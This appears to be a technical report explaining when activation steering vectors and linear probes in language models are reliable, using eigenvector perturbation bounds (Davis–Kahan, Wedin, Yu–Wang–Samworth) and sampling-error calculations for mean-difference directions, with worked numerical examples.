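# When activation steering should succeed: what matrix perturbation theory predicts

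## What are steering vectors and linear probes, and how is their success measured?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. This can make the model's responses more flattering, for example, or make it refuse requests more often. A linear probe uses the same kind of vector to predict whether some concept is present, by measuring how far the internal numbers lie along the vector's direction without changing them.

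Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to apply. These practical advantages are most of its appeal, but steering works well for some concepts and badly for others, as do probes. Matrix perturbation theory may help explain why. This part of linear algebra bounds how far the characteristic directions of a matrix can move when the matrix changes. Researchers compute steering vectors and probes from finite, noisy tables of numbers, and a small change in the table can change the resulting direction slightly or a lot.

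### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes its output from the current vector and adds that output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In this report, it is nearly always the residual stream at that layer, written h. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

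Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 13 stays in the sum that every later layer receives, unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues also note that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged. So it makes more sense to look for concepts in directions than in single coordinates.

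### From contrasting examples to a direction

To find a direction for a concept, researchers collect examples that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. One of their questions concerns a plan to make the model speak in more slang: option (A) consents to the change and option (B) does not. They ran the model twice on the same question, once with the letter A appended and once with B, and recorded the activation at the letter. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two runs share, which is almost everything except the choice. (It leaves the difference between the letters themselves, so the positive answer has to be A about as often as B.)

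Write hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for the two activations of pair i, and dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for their difference. The simplest recipe is the mean difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

The other common recipes need a little more apparatus. Imagine every activation as a point, so that a data set becomes a cloud in a space of many dimensions. The covariance matrix C describes the shape of that cloud:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

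where h̄ is the average point. For any direction u of length one, the number uᵀCu is the variance of the cloud along u. Most clouds are longer one way than another, like a rugby ball.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, so Cu = λu, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are the axes of the ball, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The leading eigenvector, which statisticians call the first principal component, is the longest axis. If the ball is nearly round, no axis is much longer than the others, and a few new points can greatly change the direction of the leading eigenvector.

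Singular vectors extend the idea to matrices that are not square, such as the table D whose rows are the N differences. Multiplying by D turns a sphere of input vectors into an ellipsoid. The right singular vectors are the input directions that D maps onto the ellipsoid's axes, the left singular vectors are the directions of those axes, and the singular values are half the lengths of the axes. The right singular vectors of D are also the eigenvectors of DᵀD, so the same theorems tend to come in two versions, one for eigenvectors and one for singular vectors.

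Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used the leading principal component of the paired differences:

v = the unit vector u that maximises the variance of u·dᵢ

A principal component has no natural sign, since u and −u are the same axis, so they used labelled examples to decide which end counts as "more" of the concept. The remaining recipe is to train a linear classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and keep its weight vector. With logistic regression the classifier has the form

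P(positive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and v = w, up to a choice of length.

These recipes need not agree. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector v\*. The mean difference returns v\* exactly. The principal component of the differences does not exist, they observe, because identical differences have no variance. That objection is weaker than it looks. Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before computing the component, which turns a pile of identical vectors into half +v\* and half −v\*, and then all the variance lies along v\*. (Flipping signs leaves DᵀD unchanged, so in effect they take the leading right singular vector of D.)

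Im and Li also compared the methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, and the mean difference performed best on all seven. On refusal it reached 90% accuracy, against 80% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component. Their formula for the principal component omits sign flips, which may explain some of its lower accuracy. They also prove that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners, but this does not establish how the shift affects what the model writes.

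### Adding, removing, reading

Steering proper is addition:

h → h + a v

The number a is the steering strength, and a negative a steers in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B Chat with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and a = 2, the model replied that this was a great idea. With a = −2, it declined to recommend such a diet and mentioned sugar and fat. Much larger strengths made the text worse, which usually limits how strongly a model can be steered.

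Projection removes a direction instead:

h → h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

Projection removes each activation's component along v, leaving a vector perpendicular to v. The amount removed depends on the activation, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same vector.

A probe computes the score w·h + b without changing h, and predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the middle layers of a network contain. Any steering vector can be used as w. Zou and colleagues use their principal component for both probing and steering, but they warn that a direction that works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it.

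### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering vectors and linear probes both assume that concepts correspond to directions. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed that king minus queen is roughly man minus woman. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern wording, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, to a 2022 paper on toy models. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features and is false, because some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form covers only some features, so finding one that isn't a direction can't refute it.

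Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, layer, feature and data set. An experiment on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games shows why. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. The model did represent the board linearly, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong feature. A steering vector may fail for the same reason, and more data would not fix that.

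The survey also separates two claims that papers often conflate: that a linear function of the activation recovers the feature, and that the model uses this representation to produce its output. Probes provide evidence about the first claim, and interventions about the second. Within the first claim, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that the model stores as directions from features that a linear readout can recover. These can differ because a model can store far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and a reading along one picks up some of the others.

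### Two yardsticks

For steering, most of the work described here uses a measure from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, let

m = logit(desired answer) − logit(undesired answer)

Tan and colleagues computed the average m at seven strengths from a = −1.5 to a = 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. Since m is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, a steerability of 1.5 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 4.5. A negative slope means that increasing the strength lowers those odds.

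The strength a multiplies the mean difference at its natural length, so a longer mean difference gives a bigger push per unit of a. High steerability can therefore reflect a good direction, a long vector or both. The measure is also based on multiple-choice answers rather than free text. It is still used. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, apply the same slope to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and find that it tracks how well the two classes of activations separate.

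Probes are usually evaluated by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so the offset b and the length of w have no effect. Computing the AUC doesn't involve intervening on the model, so a concept can have an AUC near 1 and a steerability near zero.

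### Uneven results

In an early report, Panickssery and colleagues concluded that their method steered all seven behaviours they tried. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, steering raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts human correction) from 0.57 to 0.83. But in the same table, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, a slight change in the wrong direction.

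Tan and colleagues then examined individual inputs as well as averages. They tested 40 data sets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Both models are now old, so the numbers are best treated as historical results. Steerability varied widely between data sets, and some behaviours barely changed. It also varied within data sets. In several, the vector pushed nearly half of the inputs away from the intended answer. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled B rather than A, or was "Yes" rather than "No", even though the experimenters had balanced the labels in the training examples. Much of the variance remained unexplained.

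They also found that the data sets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical ordering). This matters for any theory of why steering fails. The two models have different architectures and training data, so such a close match would be unlikely if the failures were accidents of one network. Something about the concept, or about the examples people wrote for it, affects steering in both models.

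Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether changing the prompt format makes steering vectors more reliable, using 36 data sets and Llama 2 7B Chat. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Averaged over the data sets, vectors from all seven types moved the model in the intended direction, and none clearly beat the rest. Yet about a third of the individual samples moved the wrong way, from 3% in the best data set to 50% in the worst. Changing the prompt type changed the vectors' directions without making them more reliable. The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

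Steering moved a third of the samples in the opposite direction from the one intended, and a shortage of examples was not the cause. Braun and colleagues report that once they drew 200 to 500 examples of a given prompt type, fresh draws gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

Measuring a steering vector's success therefore involves three questions. The first is whether the estimate is stable, so that a new sample of examples would give nearly the same direction. The second is whether the direction stays valid at another layer or in a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model during or after training). The third is whether adding the vector changes the output in the intended way. Perturbation theory applies most directly to the first question. It can help with the second when we know something about how much the activations or weights have changed. The third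 depends on what the later layers compute from the altered activation, and a theorem about the matrix of examples contains no information about those layers.

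## How far can an eigenvector move when its matrix changes?

Suppose a researcher computes the leading principal component of 200 activation differences, then repeats the calculation with 200 new ones. Call the first covariance matrix A and the second A + E, where E is the perturbation. How large can the angle be between an eigenvector of A and the matching eigenvector of A + E? The same question arises when A is the covariance matrix that infinite data would produce and A + E is the one computed from the researcher's sample.

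*First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019) distinguishes two traditions in perturbation theory. The first, which goes back to Rayleigh in the 19th century, writes the new eigenvectors as a power series in the size of the matrix's change. The second, from numerical linear algebra, proves upper limits on how far the eigenvectors can move. A series estimates where an eigenvector goes, but it can be badly wrong when the matrix changes a lot. An upper limit holds for every perturbation of a given size, so it has to allow for the worst one.

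Below, A and E are symmetric unless stated otherwise, as covariance matrices always are. A has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … with unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …. A tilde marks the same quantities for A + E.

### Eigenvalues are stable

The operator norm ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. For a symmetric matrix, it equals the largest eigenvalue once we ignore signs. Weyl's inequality states that

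|λ̃ᵢ − λᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i

A perturbation of norm 0.1 therefore moves no eigenvalue by more than 0.1, regardless of the size of the matrix or how close together its eigenvalues are.

An eigenvector can move far even when its matrix changes very little. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Let A have 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let A + E have 1 in both diagonal entries and ε in the other two. The leading eigenvector of A lies along the first coordinate axis, while that of A + E is 45° away for any ε > 0. The angle stays the same as ε shrinks because the gap between A's eigenvalues is 2ε, which shrinks in proportion to the perturbation.

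The eigengap is the distance between the eigenvalue of interest and the nearest other eigenvalue. To judge how far the perturbation E can move an eigenvector, we need to compare the size of E with the eigengap.

### The first-order formula

To see where the gap comes from, let the perturbation grow gradually, so that the matrix is A + tE and t rises from zero. Each eigenvector satisfies (A + tE)vᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ and λᵢ now depend on t. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

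E vᵢ + A vᵢ′ = λᵢ′ vᵢ + λᵢ vᵢ′

Now take the dot product of both sides with another eigenvector vⱼ. The term with λᵢ′ vanishes because vⱼ and vᵢ are perpendicular, and vⱼ·A vᵢ′ equals λⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ′) because A is symmetric. What remains is

vⱼ·vᵢ′ = (vⱼ·E vᵢ) / (λᵢ − λⱼ)

So eigenvector i gains a component along every other eigenvector j. The numerator measures how strongly E mixes the two directions, and the denominator is the difference between their eigenvalues. Taking the dot product with vᵢ instead gives λᵢ′ = vᵢ·E vᵢ, which has no denominator, consistent with Weyl's inequality. *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (Bamieh, 2020) derives the formula for all the eigenvectors at once and notes that an eigenvector of fixed length starts to move at right angles to itself, like a point moving on a sphere.

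The derivation assumes the eigenvector changes smoothly. Greenbaum and colleagues prove that it does when the eigenvalue is simple, meaning no other eigenvalue equals it. Even then, the formula is exact only in the limit of small t.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem

In 1970 Davis and Kahan proved a limit that holds for perturbations of any size, as long as a certain gap stays open. For a single eigenvector, let θ be the angle between vᵢ and ṽᵢ. Let δ be the distance from λᵢ, an eigenvalue of A, to the nearest of the *other* eigenvalues of A + E. Then

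sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

The proof for one eigenvector takes a few lines. Take any other eigenvector ṽⱼ of A + E. Its dot product with (A + E)vᵢ is λ̃ⱼ(ṽⱼ·vᵢ), and its dot product with A vᵢ is λᵢ(ṽⱼ·vᵢ). Subtracting one from the other,

ṽⱼ·E vᵢ = (λ̃ⱼ − λᵢ)(ṽⱼ·vᵢ)

We square both sides and sum over all j other than i. The left side is then at most ‖E vᵢ‖², which cannot exceed ‖E‖². On the right, each squared difference of eigenvalues is at least δ², and the squared dot products sum to sin²θ, so the total is at least δ² sin²θ. The identity in the middle is nearly the same as the first-order formula, but it is exact because the denominator contains an eigenvalue of the perturbed matrix.

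The proof also shows that ‖E vᵢ‖ could replace ‖E‖ in the bound. Chen and colleagues keep this sharper version because ‖E‖ can be large even when ‖E vᵢ‖ is small.

Davis and Kahan stated their theorem for whole subspaces, which avoids the trouble with repeated eigenvalues, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains. Comparing two subspaces of the same dimension generally takes more than one angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later principal angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their subspace, until the dimensions run out. Two lines have just one principal angle, the ordinary angle between them. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle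 is zero and their second is the tilt between them. To compute the principal angles, one puts perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of two matrices, U and W. The singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of the angles, whichever such vectors one picks.

For subspaces, the theorem bounds the sine of the largest principal angle by the same ratio, ‖E‖/δ. This bound applies when the chosen eigenvalues of one matrix lie in an interval and the unwanted eigenvalues of the other lie at least δ outside it (Lutzeyer and Walden, 2019, *Extending the Davis-Kahan theorem for comparing eigenvectors of two symmetric matrices I*). If the two sets of eigenvalues interleave instead, the bound is multiplied by π/2.

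### Using only the original gap

The quantity δ is awkward because it mixes the eigenvalues of two matrices. A statistician who makes an assumption about the true covariance matrix must then argue separately that the sample eigenvalues haven't wandered into the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed this step. If "gap" is the distance from λᵢ to its nearest neighbour in A alone, then

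sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

The factor of 2 comes from bounding two terms separately. The vector (A − λᵢ)ṽᵢ would be zero if the eigenvector hadn't moved. It equals (λ̃ᵢ − λᵢ)ṽᵢ − E ṽᵢ, and each term has length at most ‖E‖, the first by Weyl's inequality, so the vector has length at most 2‖E‖. Its length is also at least gap × sin θ, because A − λᵢ stretches every direction perpendicular to vᵢ by at least the gap. Therefore sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

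The statement holds whichever matrix is treated as the original, so someone who has only the sample covariance matrix can use its eigengap, though they still need an estimate of ‖E‖.

Yu and colleagues also show that no constant below 2 would work in general. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, a perturbation can lower the first to just under 2 and raise the second to 2. This reverses their order, so the leading eigenvector rotates by 90° and sin θ is 1, while the bound is barely above 1. For small rotations, the bound can be twice the true value.

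### Wedin's theorem for singular vectors

Wedin published the corresponding theorem for singular vectors in 1972. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the two largest singular values of D, the table of activation differences, and let E now be the change in the table. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the singular gap σ₁ − σ₂, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖E‖)

for both the left and the right leading singular vectors.

A standard trick connects this to the symmetric case. A larger matrix with D and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros in the diagonal blocks is symmetric. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the nonzero singular values of D and their negatives, and its eigenvectors are the left and right singular vectors of D, stacked, so theorems about eigenvectors also apply to singular vectors.

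Yu and colleagues give a version that needs no condition on ‖E‖:

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

This bound comes from applying their eigenvector bound to DᵀD, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of D. With σ₁ = 10, σ₂ = 6 and ‖E‖ = 1, it is 0.66, while Wedin's bound is 0.33. Wedin's bound is tighter here, but it no longer applies once ‖E‖ reaches the gap σ₁ − σ₂ = 4.

### A two-by-two example

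The smallest interesting case can be solved exactly. Let A have 1 + g and 1 on its diagonal, so that the eigengap is g, and let E put 0.1 in the two off-diagonal places. The operator norm of E is 0.1. For any symmetric 2×2 matrix, the tangent of twice the angle from the first axis to an eigenvector is twice the off-diagonal entry divided by the difference of the diagonal entries. Hence

tan 2θ = 0.2 / g

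The table compares the exact rotation with the first-order estimate and with the two upper limits.

| Gap g | Exact angle θ | First-order estimate of θ | Exact sin θ | Davis–Kahan limit on sin θ | Yu–Wang–Samworth limit on sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 0.0985 | 0.0990 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 31.7° | 45.0° | 0.526 | 0.618 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 43.6° | 84.3° | 0.689 | 0.951 | 20 |

With a gap of 1, the first-order estimate is accurate to a tenth of a degree, and the looser of the two limits still confines the eigenvector to within 11.5° of its original direction. With a gap of 0.1, that limit on the sine of the angle is 2, which rules nothing out because a sine can't exceed 1. In this example, the limit is uninformative whenever the gap is below 0.2, twice the norm of the perturbation. A limit of 20 is as uninformative as a limit of 2, and it doesn't mean that the eigenvector has turned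 further.

The Davis–Kahan limit stays below 1 even in the last row, because the perturbation has pushed the eigenvalues apart. When g = 0.01, they move from 1.01 and 1 to about 1.105 and 0.905. Each shifts by less than 0.1, as Weyl's inequality requires, while the eigenvector turns by almost 45°. This separation also explains why the first-order formula overshoots. The exact tangent of θ is 0.1/(λ̃₁ − 1), but the formula uses the old eigenvalue λ₁ instead of λ̃₁, which makes the denominator too small.

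This perturbation never turns the eigenvector by more than 45°, however small g becomes. This is a special case of another theorem by Davis and Kahan. If a gap separates two groups of eigenvalues and the perturbation only mixes the groups, without changing anything inside either one, then tan 2θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap and every principal angle stays below 45°. In the example, tan 2θ equals 2‖E‖/gap. *The Tan 2Θ Theorem for Indefinite Quadratic Forms* (Grubišić, Kostrykin and colleagues, 2010) extends the theorem to a wider class of operators.

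### Unstable vectors in a stable subspace

Real covariance matrices often have several eigenvalues close together. By the first-order formula, an eigenvector in such a cluster can gain large components along the cluster's other eigenvectors, because the eigenvalue gaps in those denominators are small. It gains only small components along eigenvectors outside the cluster, where the gaps are large. The eigenvector can therefore rotate a lot within the subspace that the cluster spans, but the subspace itself hardly moves, because rotation within it leaves it unchanged.

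A three-dimensional example shows this. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 2.01, 2 and 1, and let E have zeros on its diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else, so that ‖E‖ = 0.2. Adding E to A turns the leading eigenvector by 44°, almost entirely towards the second axis, but tilts the plane spanned by the top two eigenvectors by only 7°. For the single vector, the relevant gap is 0.01, so the Yu–Wang–Samworth theorem limits the sine of the angle to 40, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane, the relevant gap is about 1, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits the tilt to 11°.

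When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every vector in their shared plane is an eigenvector, so any choice of individual eigenvectors is arbitrary. Lutzeyer and Walden note that no meaningful comparison is possible if the choice includes only some of the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. Bamieh shows that when a small perturbation E breaks the tie, the resulting eigenvectors are those of E restricted to the shared subspace, however small E is. If E is sampling noise, the data determine the subspace, but the noise determines the individual directions within it. In the 2×2 example with g = 0, the 45° direction is an eigenvector of E.

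Greenbaum and colleagues therefore describe a standard workaround of studying the cluster's average eigenvalue and its whole subspace together. If a concept fills a subspace instead of a single direction, a stable subspace may be all a researcher needs. But if the method keeps only the first principal component, two samples can give very different steering vectors even though both vectors lie in nearly the same plane.

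### An upper limit is not a prediction

It is tempting to read 2‖E‖/gap as a forecast of how far an eigenvector will turn. The case g = 0.01 shows why this is wrong. Here are three perturbations with the same operator norm, 0.1:

- Adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries turns the leading eigenvector by 0°.
- Putting 0.1 in both off-diagonal places turns it by 43.6°.
- Adding 0.1 to the second diagonal entry alone turns it by 90°, because the second eigenvalue overtakes the first.

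The gap and the upper limit of 20 are the same each time. A small gap allows the eigenvector to rotate but does not cause the rotation.

Adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix of any size shifts every eigenvalue equally without rotating the eigenvectors, however large the multiple is. Chen and colleagues use this in their proof of the Davis–Kahan theorem, where they shift both matrices by the same multiple to centre the eigenvalues.

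A large gap, by contrast, guarantees a small rotation. If the gap is ten times ‖E‖, then sin θ is at most 0.2 whatever form the perturbation takes. So the theorems can be used to show that a direction is stable, but not that it is unstable. If someone ranked concepts by eigengap and found that those with small gaps had unreliable steering vectors, that result would be consistent with the theorems, but so would the opposite. Predicting the rotation also requires knowing how the perturbation lines up with the eigenvectors, which the numerator vⱼ·E vᵢ measures.

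The theorems also cover only directions that come from eigenvectors or singular vectors. The formula for the mean difference has no eigengap, and the sensitivity of classifiers that invert a covariance matrix depends on that matrix's condition number. Even a stable eigenvector may have little to do with the concept the researcher intended.

### Moderate gaps and random noise

Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, calculate that the classical bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only when the gap is at least about 157 times ‖E‖. They aim for a tighter bound when the gap is only a few times ‖E‖ by accounting for how the noise aligns with the eigenvectors.

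For the leading eigenvector of a covariance matrix, their theorem requires the gap to be at least 4‖E‖ and at most λ₁/4. Let r be the number of eigenvalues larger than λ₁/2, and let x be the largest value of |vᵢ·E vⱼ| among the eigenvectors that belong to them. Then

sin θ ≤ 24 [ (‖E‖/λ₁) log(6λ₁/gap) + r²x/gap ]

The first term divides the full noise ‖E‖ by the eigenvalue itself, which can be far larger than the gap. The second term still divides by the small gap, but its numerator includes only x, the part of the noise that mixes the leading eigenvectors with one another. If E is a random symmetric n × n matrix whose entries have variance 1 and are independent apart from the symmetry, ‖E‖ is about 2√n, while x grows no faster than log n. In high dimensions, random noise rarely points in the few directions that would move the eigenvectors most.

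The new bound therefore beats the classical one when the leading eigenvalue is much larger than the gap, few eigenvalues are close to the leading one, and the noise is unrelated to the leading eigenvectors. Tran and Vu recommend the classical bound when the gap exceeds λ₁/4. Their theorem doesn't help when the gap is smaller than the noise, so it doesn't cover the last two rows of the 2×2 table. It also wouldn't help with a perturbation like the one in that example, where x is as large as ‖E‖.

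The constant 24 also matters at realistic sizes. When ‖E‖ = 1, the gap is 4, r = 2 and x = 0.01, the Yu–Wang–Samworth limit is 0.5. With λ₁ = 100, the new bound exceeds 1 and is useless. With λ₁ = 1,000, it is 0.42, a slight improvement. It becomes much stronger, at 0.05, only with λ₁ = 10,000 and x = 0.001. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which features of the noise matter as matrices grow, and its bound for a particular matrix may be loose.

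Random noise can also rotate eigenvectors in a systematic way. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise*, study matrices in which some rows are noisier than others. Their bound has terms like those of Tran and Vu, plus one for a bias towards the other leading eigenvectors. With two leading eigenvectors, ṽ₁ acquires a component along v₂ of roughly

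|v₂·R v₁| / (λ₁(λ₁ − λ₂))

where R is the diagonal matrix that lists the total noise variance of each row. If all rows are equally noisy, R is a multiple of the identity and the component vanishes, because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular. If they aren't, the bias can persist however many noisy copies of the matrix one averages over. Liu and colleagues checked this by averaging the component over 300 random draws of 1,200 × 1,200 matrices. Averaging cancelled the random part of the rotation and left the bias visible.

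Their proof assumes that the noise matrix is symmetric and that its entries are otherwise independent. Sampling errors in a covariance matrix aren't independent in this way, because each example contributes to every entry, so the formula doesn't directly apply to the principal components of activations.

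## How accurately can a steering direction be estimated from examples?

The eigengap limits the accuracy of a steering vector only if the method computes an eigenvector, as it does when it takes the leading principal component of paired differences. The mean difference is an average, so its accuracy depends on how noisy the examples are and how many there are.

### Sampling error in the mean difference

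Let μ be the true mean difference, the one that unlimited examples would give, and let Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ be the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations. A researcher draws n positive and n negative examples independently and subtracts one average from the other to get an estimate μ̂. Averaging n independent vectors divides their covariance by n, and subtracting two independent averages adds their covariances. The error μ̂ − μ therefore has covariance (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)/n. Its expected squared length is the trace of that matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries:

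E‖μ̂ − μ‖² = (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻) / n

To compare this error with the signal, we divide by ‖μ‖². The result is tidy if we use the signal-to-noise ratio as Bhattarai and Alhanai define it:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

The expected squared relative error is then 1/(n·SNR). If the noise is spread over many dimensions, nearly all of the error is perpendicular to μ. The true vector and the error form the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so the angle between μ̂ and μ is roughly

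θ ≈ arctan(1/√(n·SNR))

With 250 examples per class, the angle is about 4° at an SNR of 1, 11° at 0.1, and 32° at 0.01. Getting within 10° takes about 320 examples per class at an SNR of 0.1 and about 3,200 at 0.01.

Two classes can be easy to tell apart even when a low SNR makes the direction between them hard to estimate, because the SNR's denominator adds up the variance over thousands of dimensions. For example, if activations had 4,096 dimensions with equal variance in each, an SNR of 0.01 would still put the two class averages nine standard deviations apart along μ.

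The SNR also has to be estimated from data, and the estimate tends to be too high because noise makes μ̂ longer on average than μ. This adds about 1/n to the measured SNR. With 250 examples per class, two identical classes would have a measured SNR of about 0.004. A measured value of 0.01 therefore suggests a true value nearer 0.006, and an angle of 39° instead of 32°.

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a synthetic test with a known true direction. They built activations from one concept direction plus 20 to 120 active background features, in spaces of 512 to 5,120 dimensions, and computed the mean difference from 400 pairs. The background features had the same distribution in both classes, so only sampling error could move the estimate away from the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the SNR and the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.91.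 The formula predicts a close relationship because, with n fixed, the angle depends only on the SNR. They offer this as a reason SNR also correlates with steerability in real models.

### What pairing changes

Steering data usually come in pairs that share a question, so the two activations in a pair are not independent. Pairing doesn't change the estimate, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But it does change the error. If Σ_d is the covariance matrix of the paired differences, the expected squared relative error is

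tr Σ_d / (n‖μ‖²)

where n is now the number of pairs. Whatever the question contributes to both activations cancels, so tr Σ_d is usually smaller than tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻. Suppose both classes have the same variance in every dimension and the partners' activations have a correlation of 0.8. The noise is then a fifth of what it would be for independent examples, and the 32° error falls to 16°. *VIAS* (2026), which describes a method for steering several values at once, accordingly measures noise as the variation of the pair differences around their mean. Call the resulting ratio, ‖μ‖²/tr Σ_d, the paired SNR.

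The paired SNR also determines how closely individual differences align with their average. A typical difference is μ plus perpendicular noise, so its cosine with μ is about 1/√(1 + 1/SNR), where SNR is the paired SNR. A typical cosine of 0.3 implies a paired SNR of about 0.1. A typical difference would then be more than 70° away from μ, but the average of 250 differences would be about 11° away.

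### The principal component of the differences

Now take the other recipe, which keeps the direction u along which the average of (u·dᵢ)² is largest. With unlimited pairs, this is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix

M = E[ddᵀ] = μμᵀ + Σ_d

The matrix μμᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖μ‖², whose eigenvector points along μ. If Σ_d were zero, the recipe would return exactly the right direction. We can therefore treat Σ_d as a perturbation of μμᵀ, whose eigengap is ‖μ‖². The bound that Yu and colleagues proved then gives sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ_d‖/‖μ‖². Since adding a multiple of the identity rotates nothing, we can first subtract the midpoint of Σ_d's eigenvalue range, which tightens the bound to

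sin θ ≤ (largest eigenvalue of Σ_d − smallest eigenvalue of Σ_d) / ‖μ‖²

If the noise has equal variance in every direction, the right side is zero and the principal component is exactly μ. Noise concentrated in one direction can pull the principal component away from μ. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pairs, n, because it measures a bias that would remain with unlimited data. The error of the mean difference depends on the total variance, but averaging divides that variance by n.

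Estimating the direction from a finite sample adds a second error. If M̂ is the sample's second-moment matrix, the angle θ between the leading eigenvectors of M̂ and M satisfies sin θ ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖/gap, where the gap is now the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of M.

The principal component of the differences can be the wrong direction. Suppose that ‖μ‖² = 4 and that the differences also vary along one unrelated direction, perpendicular to μ, with variance 9. This direction might represent the length of the answer, which differs within each pair but is as often longer on the positive side as on the negative. M has eigenvalue 4 along μ and 9 along the unrelated direction, so the principal component is the unrelated direction, 90° from μ. The mean difference from 250 pairs has a typical error of √(9/250) ≈ 0.19 along the unrelated direction. Since μ has length 2, the mean difference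 is off by about 5°.

In the table, the signal strength varies while the unrelated variance stays at 9. The values are calculated assuming that the average along the unrelated direction is one standard error from zero and that the mean square along it is exactly 9.

| ‖μ‖² | Eigengap of M | Error of mean difference, 250 pairs | Error of principal component, 250 pairs | Error of principal component, unlimited pairs |
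|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5.4° | 85.7° | 90° |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.5° | 33.4° | 0° |
| 16 | 7 | 2.7° | 6.1° | 0° |
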